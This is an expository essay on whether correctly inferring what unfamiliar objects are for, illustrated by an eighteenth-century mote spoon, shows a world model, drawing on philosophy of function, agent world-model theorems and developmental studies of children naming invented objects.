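# Inferring the function of unfamiliar objects as evidence of world models

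## Affordance, function and world model: what the question is

People can often tell what an unfamiliar object is for by looking at it. Developmental psychologists study this ability in children, neuropsychologists study how brain injury damages it, and engineers have tried to build it into robots. Multimodal AI models, which take images or video as well as text, can now sometimes do this too. Researchers care partly because one explanation is that the person or machine has a world model, which is information about how things behave that can be used to predict the results of an action. But the person may instead have seen the object in a book, or may be repeating what they know about a similar-looking object, and a correct answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

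Sometime between 1774 and 1780, the London silversmith George Smith III made a silver object 14 centimetres long and about 11 grams in weight. At one end is an oval bowl, 2.5 centimetres across, with holes cut through it. A thin handle runs back from the bowl and narrows to a point, where the handle of an ordinary spoon would broaden for the fingers. What is it for?

It is a mote spoon, "mote" being an old word for a speck of dust. The *strainer spoon* entry in the catalogue of the Victoria and Albert Museum in London states that the pointed end was for clearing tea leaves out of a blocked teapot spout. Historians disagree about the bowl. Some think it lifted stray leaves out of poured tea. Others think its holes let dust fall away from the dry leaves as they were taken out of the caddy, the box where a household kept its tea. The label for *Mote spoon* at Colonial Williamsburg, a museum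 of eighteenth-century life in Virginia, treats the skimming of cups as generally agreed, and cites a 1697 *London Gazette* notice about strainer teaspoons with narrow pointed ends. So the experts, who have the spoons themselves and the silversmiths' advertisements and accounts, agree about the pointed end but still argue about the bowl. Anyone who wants to mark a guess about the spoon's function as right or wrong therefore has to decide what would make it right.

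### What an object allows and what it is for

The psychologist James Gibson (1979), in *The Theory of Affordances*, made up the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. Applied to objects, an affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given agent. The agent is part of the definition. A surface affords sitting if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and knee-high, and knee-high for a child is not knee-high for an adult. An adult can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube, because the hand has to span two opposite faces. Within those limits an affordance is a fact about the world. It does not come and go with the agent's needs, and the agent can miss it or get it wrong, as when someone walks into a closed glass door. (Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly, without any internal model.)

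An object has many affordances. Gibson's example is a stone, which can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob. An adult could use the mote spoon to stir, to drain olives, to pin up hair or to prise a winkle out of its shell. Its function, what it is *for*, is much narrower. Gibson blurred this distinction when he wrote that a postbox affords letter-mailing to a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system. The metal box offers any passer-by a slot that accepts flat paper. The paper then travels to another city because of the post office, which nobody could discover by looking at the slot alone.

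Philosophers disagree about what determines an object's function, so the same spoon can have different functions on different accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry gives the standard definition of an artifact as an object that someone made intentionally to accomplish some purpose, and for one group of theorists that purpose is the function. Karen Neander, for instance, thinks an object has a function if its designer believes or hopes it will have a certain effect and selects it for that effect. On this view, if George Smith cut the holes to sift dust, then the bowl's function is to sift dust, even if it sifts badly and every customer used it on their cup instead.

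*Functional analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines function without reference to the maker. A part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing φ if *x* can do φ in *s*, and if a correct explanation of some capacity of *s* appeals in part to that fact. For example, a tea table can serve tea without leaves in it partly because the spoon's pierced bowl catches them, so catching leaves is the bowl's function. In another system, the same spoon would have a different function. According to the *Mote Spoon* record in Connecticut's CT Collections, people also used these spoons to take cloves and lemon seeds out of punch.

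One worry is that this account assigns functions too freely, since the spoon also contributes to the clinking noise of a tea party. Cummins answers that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, with the organisation of the parts explaining the rest. He admits that this is a matter of degree. His account also has trouble with tools that fail, because a strainer that could never strain has no straining function, even if its maker intended it to strain.

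Other philosophers explain function by history. Larry Wright's idea, as Cummins reports it, is that the heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it makes a thumping sound, so pumping is its function. Cummins complains that this "because" needs explaining as badly as "function" does. Ruth Millikan defines an object's proper function as the effect for which people kept reproducing its ancestors. On her definition, the handle's point is for clearing spouts because silversmiths kept making such points after earlier ones had cleared spouts, and a spoon with a bent tip is still for clearing spouts although it no longer can. Millikan accepts Cummins's notion alongside her own and says both seem useful in biology.

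The historical account has difficulty with prototypes, which have no ancestors. Millikan's remedy is to let the maker's intention supply a derived function, so that a new type of can opener is for opening cans even if it never opens one. An object invented for an experiment also has no lineage, so its function can only be what the inventor intended or what it does in some larger arrangement. Marking answers against the inventor's intention is therefore a different test from accepting any use that works, because only the second gives credit for a good use that the inventor didn't intend.

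### Reasoning from the maker

When people can't ask an object's maker what it is for, they tend to assume that someone designed it. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the term "design stance" for predicting what a thing will do from what its parts are supposed to do, regardless of what it is made of. For example, one can predict that a match will light when struck. The "physical stance", by contrast, bases predictions on the object's actual physical state and the laws of nature. One needs the physical stance to predict that a machine full of flood water will not run.

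Dennett was inconsistent about whether the design stance includes a designer, and Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues argue in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2010) that he had two stances. Investigators who find that a spark from a light switch set off a gas explosion may say the switch functioned as a detonator, without meaning that anybody designed it to. But someone puzzling over an unfamiliar artifact usually has a designer in mind. For artifacts, it therefore makes sense to reserve "design stance" for explanations that suppose someone made the object for a purpose.

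Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, thinks we find out what a thing is for by asking what it would be good at. The Antikythera mechanism is a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Calculations of how fast its wheels turn show that it would have accurately tracked the planets as the Greeks understood them, and for Dennett this proves it was a model of the heavens. Similarly, if an object would have pitted cherries badly, that counts against calling it a cherry-pitter. He even says the inventor is just another user, whose intentions may turn out to be of only historical interest.

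I think the best counterexample is one that Vermaas and colleagues take from two other philosophers, Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen.

Certain Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and can work as galvanic cells, so they are batteries if judged by what they would be good at. The rival view is that they held sacred scrolls, and that their makers chose the metals because they believed iron and copper protected the scrolls against divine terror. Nobody could infer that from chemistry, so if the rival view is right, a person could reason faultlessly about what the vessels can do and still be wrong about what they were for.

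### Two meanings of "world model"

Writers use "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. A slightly looser definition would include any internal record of the surroundings, even a stored picture of a mote spoon with the label "for tea". Under that definition, everyone who correctly identifies an object's function has a world model, so there would be nothing left to investigate.

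In the stricter, predictive sense, a world model is an estimate of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that the world will end up in state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Suppose *s* is a cup of tea with leaves floating in it, and *a* is dipping the pierced bowl into the tea and lifting it out. A good estimate puts most of the probability on the leaves ending up in the bowl and the tea running back into the cup. If the leaves are finer than the holes, the probability should shift towards the leaves staying in the cup, even though the object's label stays the same.

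In Zhu's formal setting, the agent may observe only part of the state, which is a particular problem with unfamiliar objects. A photograph of the spoon shows its outline and holes but not its weight or how easily the point bends, so the agent has to estimate those before it can predict much. Zhu also distinguishes a world model from a policy, a rule that picks an action given the task and what the agent has observed so far. A servant who learned by copying another servant might have a good policy, fetching the mote spoon whenever the teapot clogged, with no idea what the point does inside the spout. It is harder to say whether a sufficiently good policy has to contain a world model anyway.

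Systems that answer in words also raise the problem of grounding, which is how their words or internal states connect to the things they are about. Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, objects that people project meanings onto symbols that have none, then take the reflection of those meanings as confirmation. The objection has some force here because the predictive definition lets an observer make the prediction from information the agent holds. An observer who knows about tea may read a prediction into a sentence about leaves and supply most of the physics themselves. Checking the prediction against what happens to the leaves is a partial safeguard, since it shows whether the prediction is right but not whether the knowledge behind it came from the system or the observer.

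### Five ways to get the spoon right

Someone who sees a photograph of the mote spoon and replies that it strains tea and unblocks the pot might have used recall, which means identifying the object and retrieving its known use. Recall is fast, but only as reliable as its source. A reader of the V&A's entry will hedge about the bowl, while a reader of Colonial Williamsburg's label probably won't. The possibility of recall also makes the mote spoon a poor test for an AI model. A novel object is one whose kind the person or system has never encountered, so a rare object need not be novel. Most people have never seen a mote spoon, but a model trained on a large share of the web may well have encountered several museums' explanations of it. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data.

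Resemblance works by carrying over the use of a familiar object that looks similar. The mote spoon's bowl looks like that of a slotted serving spoon, which suggests roughly the right use for the bowl but none for the pointed end. A person who knows church silver could do worse by taking it for a communion spoon. Some spoons for lifting impurities out of communion wine also have pierced bowls, and mote spoons occasionally turn up among church plate. But Colonial Williamsburg notes that the spoons made for communion have no point, so the comparison fails on the feature that matters. Decoration can also mislead. John Jay Homestead's *Object of the Day* describes a mote spoon with holes shaped like arrows and stars, and a viewer who thinks of ornamental silverware might conclude that the holes are only decorative.

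Someone who takes the design stance asks why a silversmith would sharpen the end that people hold. They infer that it must go into something narrow, probably a teapot spout, since the spoon belongs to a tea set. Without the tea set, or without knowing that loose leaves clog spouts, they could just as easily conclude that the point is for picking up fruit. They may also be tempted to find a reason for everything, including the stars.

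Physical inference starts from shape, material, parts and mechanics. Liquid runs through the spoon's holes, and pieces larger than the holes stay behind. A stiff, tapering rod will enter a tube and push out a soft plug. This is enough to work out what the spoon can do, even if it were the only one ever made. It does not settle the historians' argument, because the same holes could drain wet leaves or sift dry ones. Comparing the size of the holes with eighteenth-century tea might favour one use, but it would not show which one Smith intended.

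The remaining way is to try the object in a cup, then in a spout, and see what happens. Trial can correct a mistaken guess about the size of the holes or the strength of the point. But it will also confirm that the spoon works very well for getting cloves out of punch, so someone who started with the punch bowl might look no further.

Of these, physical inference is the clearest evidence of a world model in the predictive sense, because the answer depends on working out what would follow from an action. Trial counts to the extent that the person learns something they can use on the next teapot, so fiddling until the blockage clears shows very little. Reasoning about the maker is evidence of a model of people, and it usually relies on some physics too, as Dennett's argument about the Antikythera mechanism relies on the gear calculations. Recall is not evidence of a world model. Resemblance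 mostly isn't either, although it is partly physical inference when someone picks the slotted spoon as the comparison because of what holes do to liquid.

The answer "it strains tea" does not show which of these produced it, and people presumably mix them. It is better to ask what would happen if someone soldered the holes shut, or made the handle out of wax and tried it on a hot teapot. Remembering only the museum label would not help someone answer either question. A person who has never heard of tea might get both right, but would fail if the examiner asked only for the spoon's function.

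## Formal and philosophical arguments from competence to a world model

Suppose someone who has never seen a mote spoon correctly predicts what would happen if a jeweller soldered its holes shut. It is tempting to conclude that they have a world model. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent can tell what a wide range of new objects do.
2. It manages this without recall or resemblance.
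3. An agent that can do this must hold information from which one can predict the results of actions.
4. Holding such information is what having a world model means.

The dispute over the supposed ancient batteries shows that a test of function may not measure whether an agent can tell what new objects *do*. The range of objects also matters, because if every pierced object in a test is a strainer, an agent can get full marks by answering "strainer" whenever it sees holes.

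Experiments are needed to rule out recall and resemblance, which is difficult because no object is new in all its parts. Someone who has drained peas in a colander already knows something about holes. If they say an unfamiliar object with holes is for draining peas, whether they are relying on physical inference or resemblance depends on whether they would change their answer if the holes were bigger than the peas. Someone who uses neither recall nor resemblance might still be reasoning about the object's maker, or guessing.

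Researchers have tried to prove mathematically the step from competence to predictive information. The dispute over the last premise is more philosophical, and concerns whether predictive information is enough for a world model if the agent never consults it.

### Extracting probabilities from choices

An early attempt was the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem only shows that a good controller is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state, which is also true of a servant who dips the spoon into every cup whether or not it contains leaves.

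Their own theorem assumes a more demanding kind of competence. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that don't change over time, and that the agent sees the complete state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage such as a wax handle melting in the tea.

The agent is "goal-conditioned", meaning that it receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth *n*. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

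Now suppose that one dip of the mote spoon clears a cup of leaves with probability *P*, and that the agent can always add fresh leaves and dip again. An examiner can find out *P* without asking for it, by giving the agent an either-or goal. The agent can ring a bell and then clear the cup at most *k* times in 25 dips, or it can knock on the table and then clear the cup more than *k* times in 25 dips. The bell and the knock only show which option the agent has chosen.

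If *P* is about one half and *k* is 2, a good agent will knock, because more than two successes in 25 dips are almost certain. If *k* is 22, it will ring. The examiner raises *k* step by step and notes where the agent switches. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is close to 25*P*, so the switching point divided by 25 is an estimate of *P*. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields a complete world model in the predictive sense. (An observer who also knew the agent's goals could then try to predict its choices, but that is a further step.)

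An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. But if it switched far from the median it would be choosing a much less likely option, and would exceed its permitted failure rate. Richens and colleagues use this to limit the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound at *n* = 2 is about 0.75, which is useless because no estimate between 0 and 1 can miss 0.5 by more than 0.5. At *n* = 51 the bound is about 0.11. A depth of 51 corresponds to the 25 dips above, because each dip takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and dipping and one for the outcome, and the bell or knock takes one more. The bound is quite loose here because, given the binomial probabilities, an agent with this failure rate must switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, only 0.02 from *P*.

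Even an agent that performs poorly must hold an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the same error bound of 0.11 requires a goal depth of 451. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the spoon's point snaps once in a hundred uses, the bound at *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the true probability, so the agent could be acting as if the point never snapped.

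Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, at depth 50 the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

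But these agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the extraction works but doesn't show that an agent built without a model will acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides better evidence on that question from a simulated two-jointed arm trained on only four goals without an explicit model. The researchers recovered an accurate model from the agent's Q-values, its estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. Agents that performed better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. However, this method requires access to the agent's Q-values as well as its choices.

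### Why one answer reveals so little

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about how probable any outcome is, because it only needs to know which action is best. Asked to get the leaves out in a single dip, it picks the pierced spoon over a solid one. That is the right choice whether the pierced spoon works 90% of the time and the solid one 10%, or the figures are 2% and 1%. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions work equally well, so any choice is optimal and the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent may still have a model, since an agent with a very detailed one would make the same choices.

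Naming an object's function in one answer seems closer to this case than to the 25 dips, because nothing further depends on the answer once it is marked. It may be even weaker evidence, since picking a spoon at least has physical consequences. The answer "it strains tea" only has to match a label, so a table that paired outlines with labels would do just as well.

The shortness of the answer isn't the problem, since in the either-or procedure the examiner also sees only one action per offer, the bell or the knock. That action is informative because the question is about a long series of events and the examiner asks it again with different values of *k*.

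Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies this with an agent that bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If the agent can only bet for or against, the same bets can be correct in two worlds with different probabilities, whatever the test. So the bets don't in general reveal the probabilities, even when the agent always bets correctly. But an agent that rarely bets badly must usually know which outcome is more likely, except where the odds are nearly even.

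The examiner can do better by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Someone who prefers betting on "the leaves end up in the bowl" to a 60% lottery, but not to a 70% lottery, thinks the event's probability is roughly between 60% and 70%. If the examiner uses *K* evenly spaced lotteries and the agent always chooses correctly, the average squared error of the estimate is at most 1/(4*K*²). The typical error could be as large as 0.5 with one lottery, but is at most 0.05 with ten. An examiner would therefore learn more from ten questions with graded odds about one dip of the mote spoon than from asking what the spoon is for.

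### Chance, hidden states and new objects

A photograph of a spoon shows only part of the state, and real agents often act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise the agent could choose between the bell and the knock by tossing a coin, which would always give it at least half the best possible chance of success but reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 dips, the bound on the error rises from about 0.11 to about 0.19.

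The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that acts at random will eventually dip the spoon 25 times, and each dip clears the cup with probability *P* whether or not the agent can see it, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. It only has to get its first decision right, and for that it needs to know roughly what *P* is.

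This argument works only because the goals are about the true state of the world. If the goals are about what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing useful can be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. So it matters whether an examiner asks about the leaves really left in the cup or only about how the cup will look.

A more serious gap is that the theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment, while an unfamiliar object changes the environment. An earlier theorem, published by Richens and Everitt in 2024, is closer to this case. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that if an agent can keep control of an outcome however someone disturbs the world, it must have learned what the outcome depends on, what those things depend on, and so on.

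Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, because transition probabilities do not generally show which of two simultaneous features causes the other. As a loose illustration, suppose every pierced spoon a servant has used was also silver. The servant could strain tea for years without knowing whether the holes or the silver strained it, until someone handed them a pierced tin spoon. But the 2024 theorem also requires the agent to cope with a large set of disturbances, and correctly inferring the functions of a dozen invented objects falls well short of that.

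Competence is also usually patchy. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a common type of agent, whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that if such an agent is imperfect, it can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 as goals get deeper. They therefore check an agent's competence one transition at a time, using the true probabilities as a reference. In a simulated maze, they put a key and a door in places where the agent had passed this check, and a pen and paper in places where it had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops when told to write on the paper.

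In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that an agent which is good at many-step tasks must encode a partial world model, but this model need only cover the actions that the situation affords. Someone who does well with strainers and picks may therefore have a good model of draining and poking but no idea what soldering does. Their success supports, at most, a model of the kinds of action they were tested on.

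### Perceiving and acting without a model

Gibson would have rejected the inference to an internal model. On his account, the light that reaches the eye already carries information about what surfaces allow, and an animal picks this information up by looking and moving around, so it doesn't need to build an inner picture and reason from it. A person simply sees that a stump can be sat on, and perhaps also that liquid will run through a pierced bowl. If so, success with a new object shows that someone perceives well.

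One reply is that the predictive definition of a world model does not specify how the agent makes its predictions. If a Gibsonian perceiver could handle the offers about 25 dips, an examiner could extract *P* from its choices in the usual way.

Another reply is that the present view often isn't enough. Suppose two spoons look identical, but the agent earlier watched someone make one of them out of painted wax. Nayebi proves that if two histories end in the same view but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that rarely bets badly must retain some information that tells them apart. Gibson's defenders can answer that people perceive events over time, and pick objects up as well as look at them. That seems fair when someone is holding the spoon, but it doesn't help much when they only have a single photograph.

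The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens and colleagues describe his view, the world is its own best model, and intelligent behaviour can come from loops of sensing and acting without an explicit representation of the world. A robot that has to unblock a teapot needn't predict whether the spoon's point will fit into the spout, because it can try pushing it in and sense whether it fits.

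Richens and colleagues reply that once an agent is general enough, its policy contains a world model even if nobody designed one into it, so engineers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a model. This only partly answers Brooks, because he was attacking explicit representations, while the theorem concerns information that might be spread throughout the agent's behaviour. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that Brooks's argument leaves room for implicit models, and that a policy optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about its environment. A robot that only unblocks teapots could therefore have as little of a model as Brooks wanted.

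Brooks's suggestion also depends on being able to interact with the world. Someone who has only a photograph of the spoon can't push the spoon into a spout. If they can still reliably predict what would happen, they must already have some of the information.

### Extracting a model and consulting one

A servant who knows nothing about tea could choose by using a card index. Each card describes one of the examiner's either-or offers and has "ring" or "knock" written on it. If the cards are right, the examiner can extract *P* from the servant's choices. By the predictive definition, the servant and the index together have a world model, although the servant has never consulted a probability.

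Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The paper's conference title is *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain", the word in the other version's title, is closer to what they prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the 2024 theorem likewise leaves open whether the agent represents the extracted model internally. Zhu observes that one can view even a plain policy as implicitly containing a model, so saying that a system "has a world model" may mean very little.

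The extraction procedure uses only a few of the possible goals, so a card index could answer all its questions. For 20 states, 5 actions and 25 trials, about 50,000 cards would cover every offer. An examiner who asks only those questions can't tell the index from an agent that works out its answers. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that nobody could write a card for each, so one could still argue that an agent good at all of them must be using something more compact.

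In a better test, the examiner changes something, for example by announcing that today's tea has much finer leaves. An agent that consults a model can revise its estimate for one dip, and its answers about bowls, cups and spouts should all change to match, while the servant would need a new set of cards. Passing is still not proof, because someone could have written cards for fine tea in advance, but each unexpected change makes that less plausible.

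An observer can also read a model into behaviour that doesn't contain one. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, a servant who stirs the tea with the spoon's pointed end looks sensible if we suppose that leaves stick to points. Harnad has a similar worry about projecting meaning onto symbols, and the remedy is again to check the supposed model against what the leaves actually do.

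Even an agent that has a good model available may not use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested AI agents that take images and text and could query a separate world model before acting. When the researchers told the agents to query it before every action, OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, still never queried it in some episodes. The agents also generally did worse under that instruction than when they could choose whether to use the model.

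## Experiments with children and invented objects

Developmental psychologists rule out recall by inventing the objects they use. In a typical study, as Truxaw et al. (2006) describe it, an experimenter shows a child an invented object and gives it a made-up name such as "dax". The experimenter then brings out two more objects, one with the same shape but a different function and one with the same function but a different shape, and asks which is also a dax. In other studies the child has to say what the object is for, or pick a tool for a job. The experimenter can demonstrate the object's use or leave the child to work it out.

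No child can have seen an invented object such as a dax at home or in a book, so children have to answer using what happens in the room and their general knowledge. This also makes it fairer to compare children of different ages, because a seven-year-old has handled many more boxes than a five-year-old but has no more experience with daxes.

Using invented objects doesn't rule out resemblance, because a new object can still have an ordinary hinge or look like a stick. It also leaves some questions without a right answer. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* (Alessandroni and Rodríguez, 2020) classes things built by experimenters as "non-objects", which look like objects or artifacts but would not be accepted as such by any community. An invented object such as a "dax" has no history of use to settle its function, and whether something of another shape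 is "also a dax" depends on what people would choose to call it. Psychologists often compare children's answers with those of adults.

### Naming by shape or by function

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found that young children mostly name new objects by shape. In a 1988 experiment they showed preschool children a wooden object shaped roughly like a U and told them it was a dax. The children then gave the name to other objects with that shape, even ones made of very different materials. In 1998 the same researchers tested shape against function, and children again named objects by shape. Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, cite this as one of six studies in which children extended a new name to objects that looked like the original but had a different function, and not to objects that looked different but had the same function. Children did this until at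 least age six or seven.

Children tend to extend a new noun to objects of the same shape, a preference psychologists call the shape bias. The bias depends on the context. Smith, Jones and Landau report that two- and three-year-olds attend to shape when someone names a solid, rigid object, but to texture or colour if the object has eyes. One explanation is that children hear many nouns for things that share a shape, and learn from this to look at shape whenever they hear a new noun. This explanation does not require them to use any knowledge of the object's function.

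Kelemen and Carey think the early experiments did not test the role of function fairly. In many of them, the object's "function" was that it could rattle, roll, soak up liquid or hold a pin, which had little to do with its shape. Learning that an object was absorbent would not help a child understand why it looked as it did.

Kemler Nelson, Russell and colleagues (2000), in *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts By Their Functions*, made objects whose structure explained their function. One was the "gidget", a rectangular object with a hinged flap that slotted into the base like a puzzle piece. After playing with it briefly, a two-year-old had to find another gidget. One candidate had the same shape, but its flap slid into the base like a drawer. The other had a differently shaped base and flap, but worked like the original. Two-year-olds tended to choose the one that worked the same way.

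Kemler Nelson and colleagues tested 112 two-year-olds in three experiments. The children named objects by function even when they had to discover the functions themselves and when all the candidate objects had some function. A two-year-old who discovers what a flap does by moving it is relying more on trial than on physical inference. But Kelemen and Carey report that three-year-olds make the same kind of choice without seeing the objects work. That looks more like physical inference, although a child might also succeed by matching one hinge to another.

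Older children also pay more attention to a function that makes sense of the object. In *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (2000), four-year-olds were more likely to name objects by a demonstrated function if it gave a plausible reason for the object's structure. They were also more likely to do so when they answered slowly, so they may think of shape first. The children in *The role of the structure of parts and of the overall object* (2006) refused to give the new name to objects that couldn't perform the function, but they relied on appearance more than adults did.

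Children may also treat shape as a clue to what the maker intended. In *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts*, an experimenter showed three-year-olds two objects of the same shape and explained why they had the same shape even though they were meant to be different kinds of thing. After this explanation, the shape bias disappeared. Perhaps these children normally assume that two things with the same shape were meant to be the same kind of thing, which is usually a sensible guess.

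A child who names an object by its shape may also know its function. Someone can know what a mote spoon does and still call it a spoon because it looks like one.

Another possibility is that function is too complicated for infants. They can see an object's shape at a glance, but to understand its function they have to connect an agent, an action, a tool and usually another object. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, tested this by trying to teach a function bias to 17-month-olds. They gave twelve infants a 12-minute session each week for seven weeks, using four made-up words. "Kivs", for example, cut Play-Doh. The experimenter showed the infant two kivs that differed in shape and colour, then a third object that had the shape of one and the colour of the other. This third object didn't cut, so the experimenter said it was not a kiv. Another twelve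 infants played with the same objects for the same time without hearing the names or seeing the functions.

When the infants were 19 months old, the researchers tested both groups with new objects, names and functions. Each infant saw one named object and had to choose another from three, one matching it in function, one in shape and one in colour. The trained infants chose the function match 58% of the time and the other group 40%; guessing would give 33%. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues conclude that infants go by shape because it is easier to see, not because function is too hard to understand.

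The groups were small, but the result suggests that infants can learn to use an object's function to decide whether a name applies to it. It doesn't show that they can infer a function. In every test trial, the experimenter demonstrated what the named object did, then silently showed whether each of the three candidates could do it too, so an infant only had to notice which one worked.

### Learning a use from one demonstration

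Children can learn what a tool is for without any physical inference. Casler and Kelemen (2005), in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, showed this with two tools that looked very different but worked equally well. They tested 16 children at each of ages two, three and four. The experimenter pushed one tool into a slot in a box to turn on a light. The child put the other tool into a similar slot in a box that served only as its holder, so the child had seen both tools used in much the same way. The experimenter also held the tools end to end and pointed out that the ends were exactly the same size.

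The experimenter then asked which tool the child needed to turn on the light, and which they needed to crush a cracker. Either tool could do both jobs. For the light, two-year-olds picked the tool they had seen in use 77% of the time, and three- and four-year-olds did so 86% of the time. For the cracker, two-year-olds picked that tool 31% of the time, three-year-olds 34% and four-year-olds 23%. Guessing would give 50%, and the three-year-olds' 34% was not reliably below that. The children chose similarly one to three days later, and said that their teacher, who had not seen the demonstration, would need the same tools.

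In another experiment, four- and five-year-olds still preferred the demonstrated tool when it was out of easy reach or inside a tightly closed container. But they chose between the tools at random when they had to crush a cracker, whereas adults chose the demonstrated tool only 13% of the time.

Casler and Kelemen conclude that children quickly come to see a tool as "for" one purpose. The children may instead have copied the adult when asked about the light, then picked the other tool for the cracker because they like new things. The same children did prefer new toys to familiar ones. But they didn't copy everything. After watching the experimenter choose a crayon to colour in a triangle, 88% of the two-year-olds chose the other crayon. Casler and Kelemen accept that a different principle could explain each result, but consider a single explanation simpler.

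On either explanation, the children's preference came from watching an adult. A child who has seen the demonstration can predict that pushing this tool into the slot will turn on the light, even without knowing why it works. That prediction is a small piece of a world model in the predictive sense. We don't know whether the children expected the other tool to fail, because the experimenter asked which tool they needed, not what would happen if they used the other one.

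Social information can lead children to pick the worse tool. Casler and Kelemen describe an experiment in which an absent-minded adult picked up a good tool, apparently realised this was a "mistake", and exchanged it for an obviously worse one. Many two- and three-year-olds then chose the worse tool. Kelemen and Carey report another study, in which three-year-olds chose between a pestle and a fluffy object for crushing a cookie. Some chose the fluffy object, but only if the experimenter had told them it was "made for" crushing. Telling two-year-olds this did not have the same effect.

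According to Kelemen and Carey, one- to three-year-olds already consider shape, rigidity and length when they choose tools for pushing, pulling and crushing, so the three-year-olds with the fluffy object seem to have trusted the adult over what they could see. Trusting adults may be a good policy for a child surrounded by artifacts whose workings are hidden, but it means a child's choice of tool can be a poor guide to what the child knows about materials.

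When an object's structure does fit its function, it can also be hard to tell whether a child inferred the function from the structure or learned it by watching an adult. Phillips, Seston and Kelemen (2012) note that in some of Kemler Nelson's experiments, and in a study where 15-month-olds learned to use an effective tool, an adult first demonstrated the objects to the child. Versions without a demonstration are therefore much better evidence of physical inference.

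### What it was made for and what people do with it

The design stance requires knowing that a tool is "for" something and also considering what its maker intended. To test whether children consider the maker's purpose, researchers tell them about an object that one person made for one purpose and another person uses for something else.

Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, asked children and adults whether an object made for making tea, but now used to water flowers, was a teapot or a watering can. Adults and six-year-olds went by what it was made for. Four-year-olds did not, and the order in which the story mentioned the two uses influenced their answers. When explaining their answers, four-year-olds almost never mentioned where the object came from. Matan and Carey concluded that children begin to organise their understanding of artifacts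 around the original function between the ages of four and six.

Kelemen had already found signs of the design stance at a younger age. In a 1999 study, a group of four- and five-year-olds heard about invented objects, such as one that somebody made to squeeze lemons and then gave to someone else, who used it to pick up snails. When asked what the objects were for, the children tended to give the maker's purpose, even when the new owner deliberately and repeatedly used the object for the other purpose. In a later study with physical invented objects, three-year-olds chose at random, but four- and five-year-olds again favoured the maker's purpose, with five-year-olds choosing it 72% of the time.

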